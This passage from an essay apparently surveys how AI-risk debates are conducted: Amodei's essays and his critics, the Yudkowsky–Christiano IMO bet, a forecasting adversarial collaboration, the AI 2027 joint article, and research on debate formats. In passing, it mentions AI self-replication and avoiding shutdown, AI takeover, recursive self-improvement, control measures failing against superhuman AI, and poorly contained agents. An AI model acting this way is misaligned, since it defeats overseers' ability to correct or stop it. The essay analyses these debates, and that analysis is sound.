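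According to Asianet Newsable, David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, told Anthropic and OpenAI that the simplest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it." Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had not proposed to stop building superintelligence, so the reply would have better suited a company that had signed the 2025 statement. Sacks's broader point does apply to Amodei, because the two leading companies could slow down a good deal before they needed a new law.

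The investor Michael Burry called the proposal self-serving because it would protect established companies from competitors. As with the extinction statement, this criticism is a reason to look closely at who would write the rules, but not to think that AI is safe. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, rejected the request itself. At a conference where Amodei had repeated his call, Huang said, "Run as fast as you can," according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

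LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reports that he also called effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about AI, "super toxic". He called Amodei "deluded", which conveys his opinion of the man without showing where the essay goes wrong. His argument about leaky sandboxes is more useful, and it may support part of Amodei's plan. If the attack on Hugging Face happened because a company contained its agents badly, outside evaluators who check companies' practices could help prevent another. LeCun could accept such evaluations and still see no reason to slow research.

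### Too little, too late

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went through the employees' letter clause by clause and thought it was "still softpedaling". The signatories began by writing that AI could help create a much better future but "that outcome is not guaranteed." Soares said that engineers would not describe a bridge that way if some of them gave it a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation and others gave it more than 90%. He responds to what the signatories actually wrote, but his summary of expert opinion leaves out people like LeCun and Ball, who put the risk far below 2%.

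Soares suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean the recent break-ins, while many signatories meant future machines that could replace humanity. The phrase would then reassure readers while expressing those signatories' fears. Mowshowitz replied that the wording was "maximally ambiguous on purpose", and he approved, because a more explicit letter would have attracted fewer signatures. Tegmark had defended the 2025 statement in the same way. In both cases, the vague wording helped to gather support but made it harder to tell what the supporters had agreed to.

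Amodei was not always fair to people who wanted stronger measures than he did. In his September essay, he wrote that pausing AI had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He meant that the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. That argument is reasonable, but the pause letter had proposed using the time to write shared safety rules.

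In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* criticised people who imagined that building AI was like rolling dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster". It named nobody, and Tegmark at least doesn't fit the description. His figure of over 90% was for a world without safety rules, and he was campaigning for rules because he thought they would lower it.

The second essay proposes five principles for legislation, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable". But such limits would forbid AI from fully taking over its own development, which is one of the most discussed routes to superintelligence. He had therefore moved closer to the 2025 signatories than his rejection of a pause suggests.

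Mowshowitz replied in December, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that even the high standard Anthropic wants other companies to match is "woefully inadequate". He also wrote that Amodei "admits" Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to lead by example. Amodei had admitted only that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and had denied that his strategy meant rushing to build safe AI before others built unsafe AI. Mowshowitz may be right about what the strategy amounts to in practice, but Amodei would not accept the paraphrase.

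Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The 2025 signatories instead want superintelligence prohibited by default, until the public wants it and scientists agree that it is safe. If experts remain as divided as they are now, the signatories' rule would block superintelligence, while Amodei's would let Anthropic continue until it changed its own mind.

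## Dialogues and joint forecasts without a live audience

Amodei and his critics mostly answered each other in separate essays, so neither side needed the other to approve its paraphrases. Participants in three other exchanges had more chance to check what their opponents meant. Yudkowsky argued with two fellow researchers in a private chat in 2021. Over eight weeks in 2023, a group of 22 forecasters tried to work out why they disagreed. In 2025, writers with opposite expectations of AI published a joint article.

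### Yudkowsky and Ngo on alignment

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, took the danger from AI seriously but was less sure than Yudkowsky that alignment would fail. The two discussed this in writing on Discord, a chat service, in September 2021. Nate Soares moderated, though he was hardly neutral because he worked at Yudkowsky's institute. He and Ngo kept running summaries that other people could comment on. These were planned from the start, unlike the summary Bengio wrote partway through the Facebook thread.

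Ngo and Yudkowsky could choose their topics as they went. They began their second conversation by agreeing to discuss Ngo's view that Yudkowsky was wrong about recursive self-improvement and consequentialism, which here means choosing actions for their results. Ngo also wanted to know what Yudkowsky meant by "utility functions". According to Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, a reader's notes on the series, Yudkowsky thought these abstractions applied usefully to real systems, while Ngo thought they were wrong or at least messier to apply than Yudkowsky believed. Hanson had made a similar complaint in 2008.

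Less than two weeks later, Ngo noticed that he had spent much of the discussion "poking Eliezer about his views", so he set out his own in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. A debater on stage can ask hard questions all evening without having to defend a position. Ngo started by observing that AI had mastered chess and other grand challenges with systems much less general than people had expected to need.

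Other researchers joined the discussion afterwards. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) begins with summaries of the Ngo debate and comments on them. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, then revised his summary, which appeared as a numbered argument in the Alignment Newsletter (2022). Most people who read a summary of the Munk Debate read one that none of the speakers had checked.

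### What "slow takeoff" means

Yudkowsky's other main opponent was Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and expected a slower takeoff. On 14 September, Yudkowsky read Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* and typed his objections as he went. Christiano had defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The word "slow" was misleading, because an economy that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, several times faster than today's.

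Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed at once about one of Christiano's headings, "Slower takeoff means faster progress". Christiano meant that in a slow takeoff, AI would change the world a great deal before anyone built a superintelligence. But Yudkowsky called the heading's phrasing "disingenuous", because people who expect a slow takeoff usually think AI will have a large impact "later relative to right now".

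The two men were measuring "sooner" from different points. Suppose that in a fast takeoff, superintelligence arrives in 2035 with almost no warning, while in a slow one, AI starts to transform the economy in 2036 and becomes superintelligent in 2040. The slow takeoff brings big changes sooner relative to superintelligence, because they start four years before it rather than just before it. But they start a year later on the calendar, in 2036 rather than 2035. Both men could therefore be right about which takeoff brings change sooner. Yudkowsky's charge of disingenuousness was unnecessary, but his objection exposed the difference in how they were measuring. They still disagreed about whether AI would transform the economy before it became superintelligent.

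In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander traced the dispute to 2008 and wrote that Hanson had expected "a gradual affair". The word "gradual" is misleading, and the Econlib blogger had also used it in 2013.

### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky also looked for events that would show which of them was right. Yudkowsky named several that he thought more likely "in Paul's universe" than in his own, and asked Christiano about them. Christiano rejected some of them, which showed Yudkowsky that he had partly misread Christiano's view. For example, Christiano didn't expect there ever to be many "$10M+ programmers", or anyone to spend $10 trillion on training one model before misaligned AI was already a danger.

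They then failed to agree on a test based on economic growth. Christiano was willing to give a more than 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence would probably end the world first, so he could win before 2045 only once disaster looked so close that there was no time left for four such years. Christiano called this "kind of unsatisfying". They also looked for something that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano did not, but found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days".

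Two people who disagree mainly about a sudden jump at the end may expect much the same things until it happens, so this wasn't stubbornness.

They did find one smaller disagreement, about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest of six problems for secondary school students. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the predictions, which the fullest copy of his post gives as follows:

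- Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI built before the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 contest would be able to solve its hardest problem. This normally meant problem 6. It meant problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.
- He gave an 8% chance that such an AI would be able to win a gold medal.
- Yudkowsky gave "at least 16%" for the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that wins gold. Christiano later treated this as 16% exactly.

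They staked credibility instead of money. Christiano measured it in bits, where one bit doubles the weight an observer gives one forecaster relative to the other. The winner's gain depends on how much more probability he gave to what happened:

- If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky gains log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit.
- If none does, Christiano gains log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits.

The payoffs are unequal because both men thought a gold medal unlikely, so its absence would be weak evidence about either of them. Each could expect to gain by his own estimate, Yudkowsky about 0.05 bits at 16% (0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13) and Christiano about 0.04 bits at 8%. When a reader objected that doubling anyone's weight was far too strong, Christiano agreed that observers could reasonably update much less, since neither man had thought hard about the question. He also said that a gold medal might raise his own probability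 of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold medal standard by solving five of the six problems. Yudkowsky had won in substance, but the bet's exact terms were open to dispute. He had at one point spoken of the technical capability existing "by the end of 2025", while Christiano wanted an AI built *before* the contest. In a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a Manifold prediction market based on the bet, Christiano said he hoped both would use his version. The market would resolve to "yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. One reader of Christiano's post thought OpenAI's result didn't yet meet the bet's standards but was "pretty close to 'EY wins'", while another thought it met Yudkowsky's wording. OpenAI announced its result within days of the contest, so it had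 probably built the system beforehand, as Christiano's version required.

The systems did not solve the hardest problem, which is consistent with the 4% chance Christiano had given it. Yudkowsky had given no figure to compare, so Christiano gained no credit over him. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the contest was a poor test that year because five problems were easy or medium, and only two others since 2000 had been as hard as the sixth. On this view, solving the five mostly showed improved reliability, and failing to solve the sixth ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

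Christiano had seen in 2022 that a gold medal was a weak test. An AI had four attempts, and in a lucky year it might win gold mostly on problems that are hard for people and easy for machines. He was also uneasy that his own 8% was the unusual forecast. A commenter thought that most people in deep learning would give a probability even higher than 16%. If so, the result was evidence that Christiano had underestimated AI at mathematics, but only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's theory, since many people who rejected that theory had made the same prediction or a bolder one. Another reader wrote that they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

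### Twenty-two forecasters and eight weeks

Like Christiano, other forecasters underestimated AI at mathematics. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, domain experts expected an AI to win Olympiad gold in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. The two groups disagreed much more about extinction, and neither persuaded the other. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for concern.

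*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the institute tested this suspicion. In April and May 2023, while others were arguing about the pause letter, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. In the tournament, the sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and given good reasons. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and the institute expected them to give more than 10%. It began looking for them with recommendations from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

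The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They argued on a private forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when the tone became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they tried to summarise each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Staff moderated about 35 of these calls. The sceptics had extra reading on the case for concern and three question sessions with experts on AI risk, so the institute did more to explain the concerned side to the sceptics than the reverse.

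All 22 estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100:

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The two groups' median estimates moved about five percentage points closer, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited the policy response to AI, a reason that came more from the news after GPT-4 than from anything a sceptic had told them. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

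"Existential catastrophe" here meant only extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year for at least a million years. An AI that permanently took control but left billions of people alive would not have counted, although it would under the broader definition that Griffiths read out in Toronto. One concerned participant lowered their estimate because they had moved some of their probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover". This looks like a move towards the sceptics, but the participant may have been just as worried as before.

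### Cruxes that close little of the gap

The participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes and turned the best into 37 forecasting questions, all but one of which would have an answer by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated the chance of catastrophe if it did not happen. These are the group medians for six of the questions. The last column shows the gap between the two groups in percentage points.

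| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not | Gap if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% | 24.0 / 22.7 |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 5.9 / 32.3 |
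| Superforecasters change their minds | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% | 27.0 / 16.7 |
| Major powers declare war | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% | 39.8 / 18.8 |
| People develop more lethal technologies | 40% / 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% | 24.3 / 24.8 |
| US economic growth averages above 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 24.9 / 24.9 |

The gaps are only a rough guide, because the median on each question may be a different person. They do show that one answer to a question can bring the groups closer together while the opposite answer pushes them further apart. For example, the concerned group's median forecast would drop to 6% if the alignment researchers they respect changed their minds, apparently by becoming less worried, but would rise if those researchers did not.

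The researchers therefore weighted each outcome by its probability and compared pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. By this measure, learning the answer to the question about copying and shutdown would reduce disagreement the most. For the median pair, it would on average narrow a gap of 22.7 points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that any single question could explain roughly 5–10% of the disagreement. They did not ask what participants would think if several of the events happened together, which might reduce the disagreement further.

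Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a sceptic now puts the risk at 0.1% and thinks there is a chance q of learning something that would raise it to at least 1%. Today's estimate should equal the average of the possible later ones, so:

q × 1% ≤ 0.1%

This means q can't be more than 10%. Someone who is very confident can't also expect to change their mind much, so a panel with a median of 0.1% was unlikely to produce a question that closed most of the gap.

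The two sides also wanted different evidence. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would shift their views. The concerned group cared more about progress in alignment. Near-term economic growth hardly mattered to either side, although people often argue about it.

### Why they still disagreed

At the end, the researchers asked participants for each side's three best arguments. Both groups said that sceptics think extinction needs many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard and that the case for concern is mostly theoretical. Both also said that the concerned think alignment is hard, progress is fast and competition makes developers careless. The gap between the groups hardly shrank as people learned what the other side thought, so misreading was probably not its main cause in this group.

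Each side's summary of the other's arguments left something out. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics had omitted the first argument on the concerned side's list, that *survival* also needs many things to go right. Only one participant seems to have put it that way, but it is a direct reply to the sceptics' main argument. The concerned side missed two of the sceptics' points, that AIs may not want to harm people and that 2100 is too soon. The researchers themselves judged whether the summaries matched. They never directly asked participants whether the other side had understood them, though some volunteered that it had not.

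The groups disagreed less about whether AI would become powerful than about what would happen next. Both gave a roughly 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a halved population or widespread misery, the estimates were 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics. That question changed both the time limit and the list of outcomes, so it doesn't show how much of the gap came from timing alone. When the researchers kept the 2100 deadline and asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity, the medians were still 32% for the concerned and 1% for the sceptics.

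The two groups also started from different comparisons. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly. The concerned pointed out that when humans arrived on most continents, many large mammals died out. Neither comparison is a misreading of the other side. In the comments on the institute's summary, one reader suggested that the concerned need long theoretical arguments because they are predicting a break with history, while sceptics can point to the historical record. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good excuse for making them.

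Trust is another possible explanation. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would change their minds. For the concerned, the most informative question with an answer by 2030 was whether respected alignment researchers would change theirs. This may be sensible, since trusted people could have learned something new. It may also mean that people follow their own group, in which case two months of argument with the other group would change few minds.

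How the institute chose participants may matter most. The sceptics had already spent months in a tournament designed to encourage persuasion and had ended with estimates below 1%, so the institute was recruiting people the usual arguments had failed to persuade. Undecided people might have changed their minds more. The study therefore shows that understanding the other side isn't enough to make people agree, but it doesn't show how often newcomers disagree because of a misreading.

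Adversarial collaborators in other fields don't usually convert each other either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had tried it, about 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% that they had not, and 41% that it was complicated. Many of those scholars could at least run an experiment together, which is impossible for questions about the year 2100. Rosenberg and his co-authors later published a journal article on the collaboration, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), whose subtitle refers to the "limits" of the method.

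### AI 2027 and AI as normal technology

In April 2025, two groups published opposing views of AI's future. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor, who had criticised the pause letter, argued that AI would spread gradually, like electricity or the internet.

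That July, Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington. They looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini wrote a first draft about what they had in common, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied it represented their views. The magazine Asterisk published the result in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

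They listed 11 points of agreement. The most useful ones concern "strong AGI", which they defined as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, as well as the best of them but faster and more cheaply. Both sides accepted that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that the result would not be normal at all if somebody built and deployed it within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't expect this to happen, and said their framework would have failed if it did.

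Russell and LeCun needed a sentence like that in their 2019 debate. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the inference but disputed the premise, and they named an event that would prove them wrong.

The title of *AI 2027* made it easy to think that its forecasters expected strong AGI in 2027. They clarified that they considered this plausible but faster than their median forecasts, which by November were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. All five forecasters thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

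They also agreed on policy. They wanted independent audits, whistleblower protections and governments that understand the industry, and they thought current AI should not control critical systems. They agreed that alignment was unsolved and that a secret burst of self-improvement would be dangerous, though Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence.

Some of the agreement is weaker than it looks. All of them thought it "possible" that AI would match or beat experts on nearly all the leading tests by 2027 or 2028, but people could agree to that whether they put the chance at 20% or 90%. They also disagreed about what such scores would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that an AI could do brilliantly on a programming test and still be unable to replace a programmer. The *AI 2027* team agreed that there was a gap but thought it was smaller, and took some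 of the tests as evidence of how soon AI could automate research.

The largest remaining disagreement was about what limits progress. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that developers could build strong AGI only through long experience in the real world, which would slow them down. *AI 2027* predicted that progress would speed up dramatically once AI could do all the research. It also argued that most ways of controlling AI would fail as AI became superhuman, which would make solving alignment essential. Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in other controls.

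A reader commenting on the article asked what evidence from the next two or three years would change each side's mind, and whether AI would still be normal technology if it did 60–70% of research tasks but people still had to supply the new ideas. The authors had not answered these questions in the article, though they said they were working together on ways to tell the two futures apart.

Each side also wrote about the other separately. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side attributes to Narayanan and Kapoor the thesis that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". That paraphrase, which they had no chance to edit, may be fair to parts of their original essay, but it is harsher than what they said in the joint article. There they described a gradual route to strong AGI as beyond the horizon they could reasonably plan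 for, and said that AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run. Their own *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* has a section on why it is hard to find a "middle ground" with *AI 2027*, and the joint article does not provide one. The two sides still "(wildly!)" disagreed about the long term, and most of what they shared was a forecast for the few years before their theories lead to different predictions.

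### What the three formats had in common

| | Conversations of 2021 | Forecasters of 2023 | Joint article of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | About three months, on and off | Eight weeks | A two-day workshop, then several rounds of editing |
| Moderator | Soares, in the Ngo conversations | Institute staff | None for the drafting, though Carlini brought the group together |
| Shared drafting | Summaries with comments | Questions and cruxes, but no joint statement | The whole article |
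| Measure of success | None, apart from the bet | Each person's forecast, before and after | A text that everyone would sign |

People had time to correct themselves, as Ngo did when he wrote up his own case. But the forecasters hardly converged in eight weeks, while a two-day workshop was enough to start the joint article. This is partly because the institute asked people to agree about 2100, whereas Carlini asked them what they already agreed about for the next few years.

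Moderation seems to have mattered less than shared drafting. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a later conversation in the same style, the two began by asking each other how to proceed, and Yudkowsky admitted that they had been "very much winging it", but they still had a serious discussion. Shared drafting is stricter than conversation because an author who finds a false paraphrase can refuse to sign. However, authors can also reach agreement by choosing vague words like "possible".

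These exchanges had no audience vote, so nobody gained by making an opponent look foolish to a crowd. The institute's before-and-after forecasts were more informative than the Munk poll, which reported only a net change. Eleven of the 22 participants moved towards the other side and four moved away, and many gave their reasons. The forecasters appear under aliases, so they could change their minds without embarrassment. Participants in the other exchanges knew that people would read what they wrote, and Alexander assumed that he and Yudkowsky could edit their log before releasing it.

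All of this is weak evidence that a quiet format *causes* better understanding, because the participants were unusual. Ngo, Christiano and Yudkowsky were all already worried about AI. The institute looked for collaborative people, and those who wrote the joint article were willing to put their names beside their opponents'. Someone who thinks the other side is deluded or dishonest is unlikely to spend eight weeks on video calls with them.

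A better test would put the same people in both settings. The closest case is the *AI 2027* dispute, because people from the two camps also held a debate. In *On different worldviews*, a blogger complained that the debaters hadn't had enough time to discuss their cruxes properly. That is only one person's impression, but it fits the workshop, where participants took two days to discover that they had no strong disagreement about the next few years.

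## What research says about formats, audiences and misreading

Linguists and psychologists have tested how formats and audiences affect arguments, mostly on subjects other than AI. They studied public policy debates, political parties and short invented dialogues, so applying their results to experts who argue about AI is an inference. None of these researchers coded transcripts of AI risk debates for misreadings to compare formats, which would be a more direct test. They also didn't study social media feeds, so they can't show whether Facebook rewarded the sarcasm in LeCun and Russell's thread.

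### What wins a staged debate

Intelligence Squared US is a debate series much like Munk Debates. *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) analysed transcripts of 108 of its debates from 2006 to 2015. In each, two or three experts per side made opening statements, argued for about half an hour and made short closing remarks. The side that gained more votes during the evening won.

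The researchers counted words to find out whether winners kept repeating their own points or took up their opponents'. For each side, a program picked the 20 words that best distinguished its opening statements from the other side's. In a debate on the motion that millennials don't stand a chance, one side's words included "debt" and "boomer", and the other's included "volunteer" and "economy". The program then looked for new words that a debater introduced during the discussion and that opponents used at least twice, and found about ten per debate.

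Eventual winners adopted more of their opponents' new words than losers did, and chance alone would produce so large a difference less than one time in a hundred. Winners also cut back more on their own opening points, although that result was weaker. A statistical model based on such counts correctly predicted the winner in up to 65% of debates, compared with 60% for a model based on applause and laughter.

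This suggests that audiences like speakers who engage with the other side, but the program could not distinguish a fair answer from a misreading. When three people checked a sample of 50 of the shared words, they judged that opponents had used 26 to challenge the original point and 7 to support it, and that 13 were not real discussion points. Zhang and colleagues also report that many of the shared words referred to different ideas in different places. In the Facebook thread, LeCun repeated Russell's word "emotions" while attributing to him nearly the opposite of what he had said, and a word count could have classed this as engagement.

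*Winning on the Merits* (2017), which covers 118 debates from the same series, found that winning sides tended to move the discussion to topics that a statistical model estimated were strong for them and weak for their opponents. The two findings are compatible, because a debater can take up an opponent's point, challenge it and use the challenge to move to a stronger topic. In Toronto, for example, a sceptic could shift the discussion from the danger of AI to a moratorium.

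Neither study shows that these habits cause a side to win, since a side with better evidence may find it easier to rebut its opponents and to choose the topic.

### What the audience's vote measures

Both studies define the winner by the audience's vote, so their results are only as reliable as that measure. Open to Debate, formerly Intelligence Squared US, still gives the win to the side with the biggest vote shift in its favor, and Munk Debates used the same rule.

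The economist Bryan Caplan called this method "deeply flawed" on Econlib just after winning a debate under it. He pointed out that someone who defends a position nobody holds at the start can't lose. He credited Robin Hanson with observing that starting out unpopular is one of the best predictors of victory.

Marginal Revolution's *Debating Economics* (2009) uses data to argue that audiences aren't simply responding to what they learn. If they were, and 30% supported a motion beforehand, then on average 30% should support it afterwards, because people can't expect new information to push them in a particular direction. But the side that began in the minority tended to gain.

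That conclusion is too quick, because a vote is not a probability. Suppose that 70% of an audience leans towards yes and 30% towards no, and that everyone is only 60% confident. The debate then settles the question in each person's mind. If their confidence was well judged, 60% of each group will keep their view and 40% will switch, so the yes vote becomes:

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54

Support falls from 70% to 54%, although everybody votes honestly and neither side argues better. The average probability that people assign to the motion is 54% both before and after the debate. Marginal Revolution's principle therefore holds for people's beliefs but not for their votes.

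*Winning a Debate*, an undated analysis of 88 Intelligence Squared debates, uses records of how individual audience members moved. In six of the debates, the official winner had won over a smaller share of its opponents than the losing side had, and also a smaller share of the undecided. One of the six was a 2018 debate on whether safe spaces are dangerous, in which 57% began in favour, 25% against and 18% undecided:

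| | Yes side | No side |
|---|---|---|
| Share of opponents it won over | 44% | 26% |
| Share of undecided people it won over | 39% | 33% |
| Opponents it won over, as a share of the whole audience | 11% | 15% |
| Official change in its vote | −1 point | +10 points |

The yes side was more persuasive per head but had far fewer people left to persuade. Wiblin made the same point about the Munk vote, and here there are figures for a real audience. The yes side started with at least 60% of the vote in seven of the 88 debates and lost six of them. It started with 67% in Toronto, so the sceptics' win there was the usual result for a debate that begins that way. Seven debates are a small sample, though. Scoring by shares isn't neutral either, because a side that started with half the vote or more nearly always won under that rule.

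Audience members can also distort the result on purpose. Epstein explains in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results* that voters at the Soho Forum, a debate series he directs, can appear to have changed their minds by voting first for the side they oppose and then for their own. Before one December debate, somebody on the negative side proposed this in a newsletter. The negative side won by 2.43 percentage points, and the Forum now labels the result "open to question". Epstein doubts that many voters read the newsletter, and he treats any margin below five points as a tie anyway. Of the Forum's first 60 debates, 14 had margins that small.

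In an audience of 1,000, 30 opponents of a motion could lower its support from 67% to 64% by voting yes at first and no at the end, without anybody changing their mind. The 67% and 64% are the published Munk figures, but there is no evidence that anyone in Toronto voted this way.

Some insincere votes are probably innocent. Many people in these debates say beforehand that they are undecided and then pick a side. A commenter on Overcoming Bias suggested they may be following a social convention of seeming unbiased until they have heard the arguments. The same convention may help explain why 92% of the Munk voters said they might change their minds.

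### Whether it pays to misrepresent an opponent

Debate audiences will vote against a speaker for an unfair paraphrase, or straw man, only if they notice it and mind. In *What makes a straw man acceptable?*, Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald (2019) describe three experiments on when people accept straw men. Participants read short dialogues in French in which the second speaker sometimes exaggerated what the first had said.

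In one dialogue, the first speaker says that having a child brings many financial costs. Participants accepted exaggerations close to the speaker's words, such as "financial ruin", more readily than distortions of what the speaker had only implied, such as "it's only about the money". They were also more accepting when the exaggeration targeted a speaker's reason rather than the position it supported. The French word *puisque*, roughly "since", made them less accepting, perhaps because it signalled that the speaker was reporting someone else's view.

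If this carries over to AI, misreadings that reuse the opponent's vocabulary, such as LeCun's reply about "emotions", should be the hardest to catch. When Ng described worries about "evil sentient killer robots", he used words that were not in the pause letter, so a reader of the letter had a better chance of noticing the misreading.

People can accept a paraphrase without being persuaded by the person who offers it. Younis (2026), in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, tested persuasion and the speaker's reputation in three preregistered experiments, each with 200 English speakers. Participants read six exchanges about which of two charities deserved a donation. Speaker A gave two arguments for one charity. Speaker B restated them accurately, misrepresented them or didn't mention them, then gave the same argument for the other charity in every version.

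| Participants' rating of Speaker B, out of 7 | Misrepresentation compared with accurate restatement | Misrepresentation compared with no restatement |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 0.39 lower | 0.35 lower |
| Reasonableness | 0.74 lower | 0.67 lower |
| Persuasiveness | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Speaker B lost some of the onlookers' trust by misrepresenting Speaker A and gained nothing from it. But restating Speaker A's arguments accurately earned no more trust than ignoring them. People often advise debaters to begin by stating the other side's view fairly, which may help the opponent feel understood, though Younis did not test that. Speaker B also never tried to refute the arguments he had restated, and a fair summary might help more when a good rebuttal follows it.

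Unlike most audiences, these participants could see Speaker A's own words. Someone listening to Ng and LeCun in April 2023 would have had to look up the pause letter to learn that it did not ask for a ban on AI research. Even with the original in view, people judged accuracy only roughly. When Younis tested his materials on another 81 people, they rated the misrepresentations 2.54 out of 7 for accuracy and the faithful versions only 4.88.

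Attention seems to matter too. Younis describes a 2009 experiment by George Bizer and colleagues in which participants chose between two fictional candidates for public office. Using a straw man helped a candidate when participants believed the election was in a distant state, but not when they believed it was in their own. Viewers who think superintelligence won't affect them might be similarly easy to mislead. The charity dialogues were deliberately free of party politics, so they don't show how people judge a distortion by their own side.

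### What opponents think of each other

People in a dispute also guess at how the other side sees them. When LeCun wrote in 2019 that Russell had called him stupid, he was overstating a remark that was already rude. *Inaccurate group meta-perceptions drive negative out-group attributions in competitive contexts* (Lees and Cikara, 2019) reports that people often make this sort of error, based on seven experiments and a survey with 4,282 people in total. In several competitive settings, but not in cooperative ones, participants consistently overestimated how negatively the rival group viewed the behaviour of the participants' own group.

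Lees and Cikara also found that people thought better of the other side's motives after learning how wrong they had been. In *The general fault in our fault lines*, researchers repeated two of the experiments with 10,207 people in 26 countries, using group divisions that mattered locally. Both the error and the benefit of correcting it appeared broadly across the countries.

According to *Exaggerated meta-perceptions predict intergroup hostility between American political partisans*, Democrats and Republicans disliked and dehumanised each other about equally, but each party thought the other's hostility was roughly twice as strong as it was. The estimate comes from a representative sample of 1,056 people and a larger group of 2,707 people followed over time.

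Guvensoy (2025) found similar overestimates between Black and White people in Britain, Turks and Kurds in Turkey, and Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland. People who had more positive contact with the other group judged its attitudes more accurately. Contact may have improved their judgement, but people who expect less hostility may also be more willing to seek contact.

All of this research is about how much people think the other side dislikes them, not what they think it claims. A sceptic could learn that safety researchers respect him and still misstate instrumental convergence. The findings are more relevant to the habit of answering an argument with a remark about motives, since someone who expects contempt has a reason to suspect bad faith. They also fit the friendly tone of the workshop on *AI 2027*, where both camps shared a task. But many of the best-known AI researchers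 have met or worked together and can check each other's published views, so they may misjudge each other less than voters who rarely meet anyone from the other party.

### Whether sceptical experts know the argument

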